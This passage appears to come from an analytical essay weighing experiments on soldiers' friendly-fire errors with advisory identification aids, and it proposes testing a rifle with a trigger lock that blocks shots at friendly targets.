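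The experiments are better evidence about what increases or reduces wrong shots than about how often soldiers fire them. Kogler's soldiers faced two enemies for every friend, a far higher share of enemies than a patrol in a town would meet, so the figure of 3.4 friendly targets out of five is weak evidence of what would happen on an ordinary street. The benefit of a reliable aid in poor light is more likely to carry over, although the aid would show every civilian as "unknown" because civilians have no transmitter.

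Evidence on failing to fire is even weaker. Nobody in these experiments could die by hesitating. Kogler could not tell whether his soldiers did not fire at one enemy in ten because they were unsure or because the target had dropped out of sight. So anyone who argues that machines must fire because soldiers often won't is relying on Marshall or on single disasters such as the Stark. The argument from speed does not have this weakness, since it depends on how fast a missile arrives, not on whether the operator is willing to shoot.

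The machines in these experiments only gave advice and could not block a shot, so the results don't show how soldiers would behave with a rifle that sometimes did. Soldiers might take more care, because they would learn from each blocked shot that they had nearly made a mistake. Or they might fire at doubtful targets more readily, believing the rifle would stop them if they were wrong. Researchers could test this on Kogler's range by replacing the voice in the headset with a lock on the trigger. The soldiers would have to know that the lock sometimes fails, and the researchers would have to count the blocked shots at enemies as well as those at friends.
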